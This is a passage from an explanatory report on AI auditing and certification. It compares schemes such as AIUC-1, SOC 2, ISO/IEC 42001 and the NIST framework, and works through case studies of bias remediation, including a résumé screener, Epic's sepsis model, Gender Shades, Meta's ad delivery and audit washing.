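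Under this division, a company that completes both parts could show customers a SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Customers should check the dates and scope of each, because they can differ. The SOC 2 report might describe last year's controls over the whole company, while the latest agent test covers one product in its current form. A customer buying a different product from that company would learn something about the company's security, but nothing about the outputs of the product they are buying.

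Desai, whose firm Schellman audits for AIUC-1, calls the pairing "a promising step". It fills a gap, because SOC 2 alone doesn't test what an agent does. But it is hard to call the review fully independent, because AIUC has several commercial interests in the result.

### When the standard's author also deals in insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC's structure creates a conflict of interest at every step.

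AIUC also risks reviewing its own work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that has contributed to the standard, AIUC's staff help the client fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not give a client that kind of help and then certify the result.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that if developers of the most advanced models had to carry liability insurance, their insurers, unlike ordinary auditors, would have their own capital at stake when judging risk.

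The argument is weaker for AIUC than for an ordinary insurer. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner such as the insurer Beazley issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how large the losses are.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 in fees and commission from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, plus a $5,000 bonus if there is no large claim. If the chance of a large claim is 2 per cent, AIUC can expect to earn:

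$50,000 + 0.98 × $5,000 = $54,900

If it refuses the certificate, it earns nothing. Losing the bonus is therefore never enough to make refusal worthwhile, even if a claim is certain. The real deterrent is future business. If a large claim would cost AIUC an amount *L* in lost customers and partners, refusal pays only when:

0.02 × *L* > $54,900, so *L* > about $2.7 million

That is possible for a young company, which could lose much of its insurance business if its main partner withdrew. The partner also has its own money at risk, so it has good reason to check AIUC's work. But it mainly needs to price the risk accurately, so it may be willing to insure a risky agent for a higher premium, while the public sees only that the agent is certified.

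Insurance also gives AIUC a financial reason to look only for harms that lead to claims. A company can see a wrongful $900 refund in its accounts, but a woman whom its hiring agent unfairly rejects may never learn why, in which case no claim follows and AIUC loses nothing.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC's own standard, because hundreds of vendors that pass the same tests may all share a fault those tests miss. Publishing the failure rates of certified agents and the number of agents that failed certification would help outsiders judge how strict AIUC is.

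### NIST's framework and the UK's plans

The US standards agency NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out where a system operates and whom it could affect, and "measure" includes testing it. Under the framework, the company chooses the tests and decides how much risk to accept.

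NIST does not certify companies against its AI Risk Management Framework, and Zeltser notes that the framework has no direct certification path. A company can hire an auditor to compare its practices with the framework, but the result is that auditor's opinion. A vendor that advertises itself as "NIST certified" for AI risk should have to explain who certified it and against what standard.

The UK government has started with the auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed forming a group of experts and professional bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills AI auditors need. Individual auditors could later be certified or registered. A qualified auditor would be more likely to spot a random-number test like those in some New York audits, but the qualification would not show that any particular hiring tool was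 fair.

The roadmap did not create a certificate for AI products or for the companies that use them. More recent UK guidance also defines independence loosely. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a 2026 toolkit for public bodies that calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they must be, so a colleague from another department might qualify.

### The schemes compared

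| Scheme | What it examines | Does it test outputs? | Who may perform it | How often | Is certification available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The auditor checks the organisation's own tests and monitoring | A certifying body, preferably an accredited one | Full audit every three years, surveillance every year | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and impartiality of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | No | A national accreditation body, such as ANAB | At accreditation and in regular checks afterwards | Accreditation for certifiers only |
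| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls | Not normally | A licensed accounting firm | Usually every year | No, the result is an auditor's report |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Yes | AIUC runs the tests, and auditors it accredits assess the controls | Tests every quarter, controls every year | Yes, for 12 months |
| AICPA and AIUC joint offering | The provider's general controls and its agent | Yes, in the AIUC-1 part | An accounting firm for SOC 2; AIUC and its auditors for AIUC-1 | Agent tests every quarter, SOC 2 usually every year | Yes, for the AIUC-1 part |
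| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | It encourages testing but prescribes no test | The organisation or anyone it hires | The organisation decides | No |
| UK assurance plans | The skills and conduct of AI auditors | No | Not settled in the 2025 roadmap | Not settled in the 2025 roadmap | Possible later, for individual auditors |

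## How do companies act on audits, and do systems improve?

A system improves after an audit or certification only if someone at the company reads the findings, changes something and checks whether the change worked. The furniture retailer's résumé screener, which selected women in Los Angeles at 0.55 times the rate for men, shows what this involves.

### What to settle before the audit

The retailer's options depend on its contract with the vendor. When the ICO audited hiring-tool providers, it found that some had tried to make recruiters responsible for all data protection compliance, usually through vague contracts. It told recruiters to give vendors written instructions on which data to use, for what purpose and with what safeguards, and to check periodically that vendors follow them. The ICO also published questions for organisations to ask before buying such a tool (ICO, 2024).

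That advice concerns personal data. For an audit, the right to test the tool and notice of updates are a start, but the retailer should also ask for:

- test access to the same version and settings that its recruiters use
- logs of every score, with the model version and cut-off, kept for at least as long as the gap between audits (14 days is no use for a yearly audit)
- access to the old version after an update, for long enough to compare the two
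- a deadline for fixing confirmed faults, and the right to leave if the vendor misses it

An auditor may need access to more than one company, as Diakopoulos points out, so the vendor may have to get similar rights from its own supplier. A small employer may not win all of these terms, but the one covering logs is the one to insist on, since nobody can recreate logs later.

The retailer and the auditor then agree the scope in writing: which offices, jobs, groups and version of the tool the audit covers, which measure it uses and what counts as a failure. They should also decide who receives the findings. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends checking that a company has an internal reviewer with enough authority who does not build or run the system. At the retailer, that person should be able to suspend the tool, because the manager who chose it has a reason to play down a bad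 result.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose the auditor traces the Los Angeles gap to two causes. The vendor's model takes points off for career breaks, which are more common among the women who apply. The Los Angeles managers also set a cut-off of 80 out of 100, while Dublin uses 60. The retailer controls only the cut-off, and can use the logged scores to see what a lower one would have done:

| Cut-off | Men forwarded | Women forwarded | Women's impact ratio | Applications for recruiters to read |
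|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (current) | 200 of 500 | 110 of 500 | 0.55 | 310 |
| 70 | 290 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.79 | 520 |
| 60 | 350 of 500 | 310 of 500 | 0.89 | 660 |

**A new threshold** of 60 brings the ratio above 0.8 but more than doubles how much recruiters have to read. It also leaves the penalty for career breaks in place. If recruiters can see the scores and interview the 50 highest scorers, women may lose out at that stage instead, so the retailer should hide the scores or measure interview rates as well. It can't set a lower threshold for women, because US law forbids different thresholds for men and women on employment tests.

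**Human review** helps only if reviewers see the people the tool harmed. A recruiter who reads only the 310 forwarded applications will not see the women the tool wrongly rejected. Reading all 690 rejected applications would cancel most of the tool's benefit, but the recruiter could read those that mention a career break.

**Withdrawal** makes sense when people could do most of the tool's work without it. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter stopped using the software for most image previews and showed full images instead. Without its screener, the retailer would have to read 1,000 applications a year in Los Angeles, which is tedious but possible.

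**Retraining** could remove the penalty itself, but only the vendor can do that.

### When only the vendor can fix the fault

Hospitals faced this problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside tests gave it an AUROC from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Hospitals could change the alert threshold or switch the model off, but they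 could not rebuild it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients.

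| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model performed better at every site. Its alerts may have slightly inflated the results, because the study identified sepsis partly from the tests and antibiotics that doctors ordered, and an alert could prompt those orders. But the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. The study did not measure whether more patients survived. The revision addressed faults that outside researchers had raised, but the study cannot show that their criticism made Epic rebuild the model.

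A vendor's repair helps only the customers who install it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Those that had switched still needed to choose their own alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan would have had to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

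The retailer could help the vendor's engineers reproduce the fault by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in whether they show a career break. It should keep the lower cut-off, or suspend the tool, until a corrected version passes a new test.

### Retesting and the next audit

When the corrected version arrives, the auditor can immediately run the career-break pairs again and rescore the 1,000 old applications. If the vendor used those same applications to correct the model, though, a good result may not carry over to new ones. The ratio among later applicants is better evidence, but it takes time to collect. Suppose the tool now forwards 70 per cent of men and 62 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.89. With *n* people in each group, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 0.8 when:

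ln(0.62 ÷ 0.70) − 1.96 × √[(0.30 ÷ 0.70 + 0.38 ÷ 0.62) ÷ *n*] > ln(0.8)

This requires about 390 men and 390 women, or more than nine months of applications in Los Angeles.

The retailer should also decide which events will trigger another audit. The clearest trigger is an update to the vendor's model. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), which tested how language models choose between physicians, found almost no preference for female doctors in one model but a clear preference for them in others. It recommends repeating an audit for every release, and its design makes this easy because the same fixed set of questions works on each new model. Other sensible triggers are a new cut-off, a new type of job, a change in where the retailer advertises and several similar complaints.

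A drop in the impact ratio is a trickier trigger. Los Angeles gets about 42 men and 42 women a month. Even if the tool forwarded 66 per cent of each in the long run, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly 8 per cent of months. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be:

1 − 0.92^12 ≈ 0.63

If the retailer used the last six months of records instead, a false alarm at any one check would be very unlikely. But it would take longer to notice a real problem, so someone should still look at the logs after a bad month. EU deployers of high-risk systems will have a legal duty to monitor them in any case.

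### What a usable report states

Readers need to know how an auditor reached a result before they can act on the finding or repeat the test. Staufer and colleagues propose "audit cards", which draw on 25 earlier papers. They want auditors to report six kinds of context, and to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The middle column applies their categories to the retailer's audit.

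| Context | What the Los Angeles report should state | Average score of the 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise, background and earlier work on hiring tools | 0.75 |
| What | The model version, jobs, office and cut-off, and the changes that would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The dates of the records, the measure, the counts behind each ratio and the treatment of applicants of unknown sex | 1.15 |
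| Access | What the auditor could see, such as logs but not the model's weights, and how much time it had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the retailer chose the auditor, what it paid and who could edit the report | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report an error | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details were mostly about people hired for comparison with the model. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. None of the reports gave conditions that would make its findings obsolete.

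The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report gets full marks for review even if it discloses that nobody reviewed it, as long as it includes the reason. The sample also includes many reports by developers about their own models, so it doesn't show how often commercial hiring audits leave out the same things. It does show what a buyer should ask for. Two of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers often read such reports only at a high level, so a plain summary matters too. A summary for a company should name the person responsible for each repair and give the date of the retest.

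### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that audits improve products involves *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of software that classifies faces by gender. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. In December 2017, they sent each company the results without naming the other companies. They published all the names in February 2018.

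Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each system's error rates for its worst and best groups:

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
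| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three audited companies released new versions of their systems within about seven months of hearing the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates also fell. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

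The comparison suggests that naming companies leads them to improve their systems, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their systems may have improved too. Buolamwini also worked on both studies. However, the researchers had not given the photographs to any company, which makes it less likely that the companies had simply trained on them. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

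IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers that its system gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. Both figures could be correct, so a report has to explain its method.

The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task that researchers had publicly audited. It warns that companies may improve results only for the tasks and groups that an audit names. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

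### Later evidence

A more recent study tested a repair that a company made under legal pressure. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had shown that Meta's system for delivering adverts could favour some groups even when the advertiser did not. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to correct this for housing adverts. The settlement compares the people who see an advert with those who were eligible to see it:

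disparity = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men account for 40 per cent of the actual views and women for 60 per cent, the disparity is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's correction for discriminatory ad delivery by buying 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the correction on for one advert in each pair and off for the other. Without the correction, the racial disparity was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests. With it, the disparity was below 10 per cent in every test and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected adverts. This assumes that the correction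 works on average, so the result is weaker than it looks.

The correction also had drawbacks that the settlement did not measure. Adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 per cent. In four of six detailed comparisons, the gap shrank while both groups saw less of the advert. Splitting an advert's budget equally among the groups reached more people from every group than Meta's method did.

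Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts, where it worked less well. Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for a hair-product advert without the correction, 55 to 60 per cent when the researchers labelled it as employment or credit, and 43 to 44 per cent when they labelled it as housing. The test covered only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the legally binding target for housing adverts mattered.

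Vendors often agree to make changes after an audit. The companies in the ICO's hiring audits fully accepted 97 per cent of its 296 recommendations and partly accepted the rest. These figures do not show how many recommendations the companies carried out, and the ICO followed up only with certain companies that had significant outstanding problems. The manufacturer of the software that chose patients for extra care did work with its critics to reduce the bias they had found.

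These cases show that audits can lead to large improvements, but not how often they do. Researchers are much less likely to study cases in which a company ignored an audit or fixed a product without telling anyone. The best-documented improvements came after auditors published specific results about named products, and in Meta's case a government could also enforce a target.

### Audit washing

Under its settlement, Meta proposes and pays an outside reviewer, whom the Justice Department must approve. The reviewer recalculates the disparities from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test adverts and receives no information on cost, so it could correctly confirm that Meta met the targets without noticing that fewer people saw the adverts. The public might take the confirmation to mean that Meta's advertising is fair.

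Critics call it "audit washing" when a company gives false assurance by presenting a narrow or weak audit as general approval, as some did with their New York hiring audits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives the example of an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme, made under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance during a period when several courts ruled against Google. Such assessments measure a company only against its own goals.

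An audit can also follow its standard and still be inadequate, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) argues about software that analyses DNA evidence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) adds that outsiders can rarely verify claims that a product has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse. ICLR's *Fairness Audits as Theater* is harsher, calling current fairness audits "legitimation theater". For example, an auditor who finds that a personality test selects men and women equally may make the test look respectable without asking whether it predicts anything about the job.

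The German Marshall Fund sets out what an audit requirement must specify to avoid this:

- **Who** does the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data.
- **What** the audit covers, including whether it looks at how people use the system.
- **Why** it takes place, such as to check a particular law or a company's claim.
- **How** the auditor judges the system, preferably by a shared standard that the auditor did not write.

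It also recommends that companies keep the records an auditor needs and face consequences if they fall short. The Netherlands Court of Audit worked under conditions close to these in 2022, when it judged nine government algorithms against a framework it had written and already published, and six failed. A private company would probably give an auditor less access than the Dutch agencies did.

Facebook's civil rights audit shows why it matters whether companies have to act on audits. In 2018 the company hired auditors led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their independent final report in 2020, they severely criticized Facebook's approach as "too reactive and piecemeal". But nothing obliged the company to act on the report. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle".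 Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

Diakopoulos partly answers the charge of audit washing by arguing that audits don't guarantee accountability but do produce information that courts, journalists, regulators and others can use. The New York audits support this view. Many were poor, but researchers could expose their missing data and odd calculations because the law made employers publish figures. Similarly, Facebook's critics could quote the company's own auditors.

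This defence works only if the published audit includes enough detail to check. An outsider can calculate the ratio and question the cut-off if the retailer reports that its tool forwarded 200 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women in Los Angeles, but not if the retailer says only that an independent firm has audited its hiring software.
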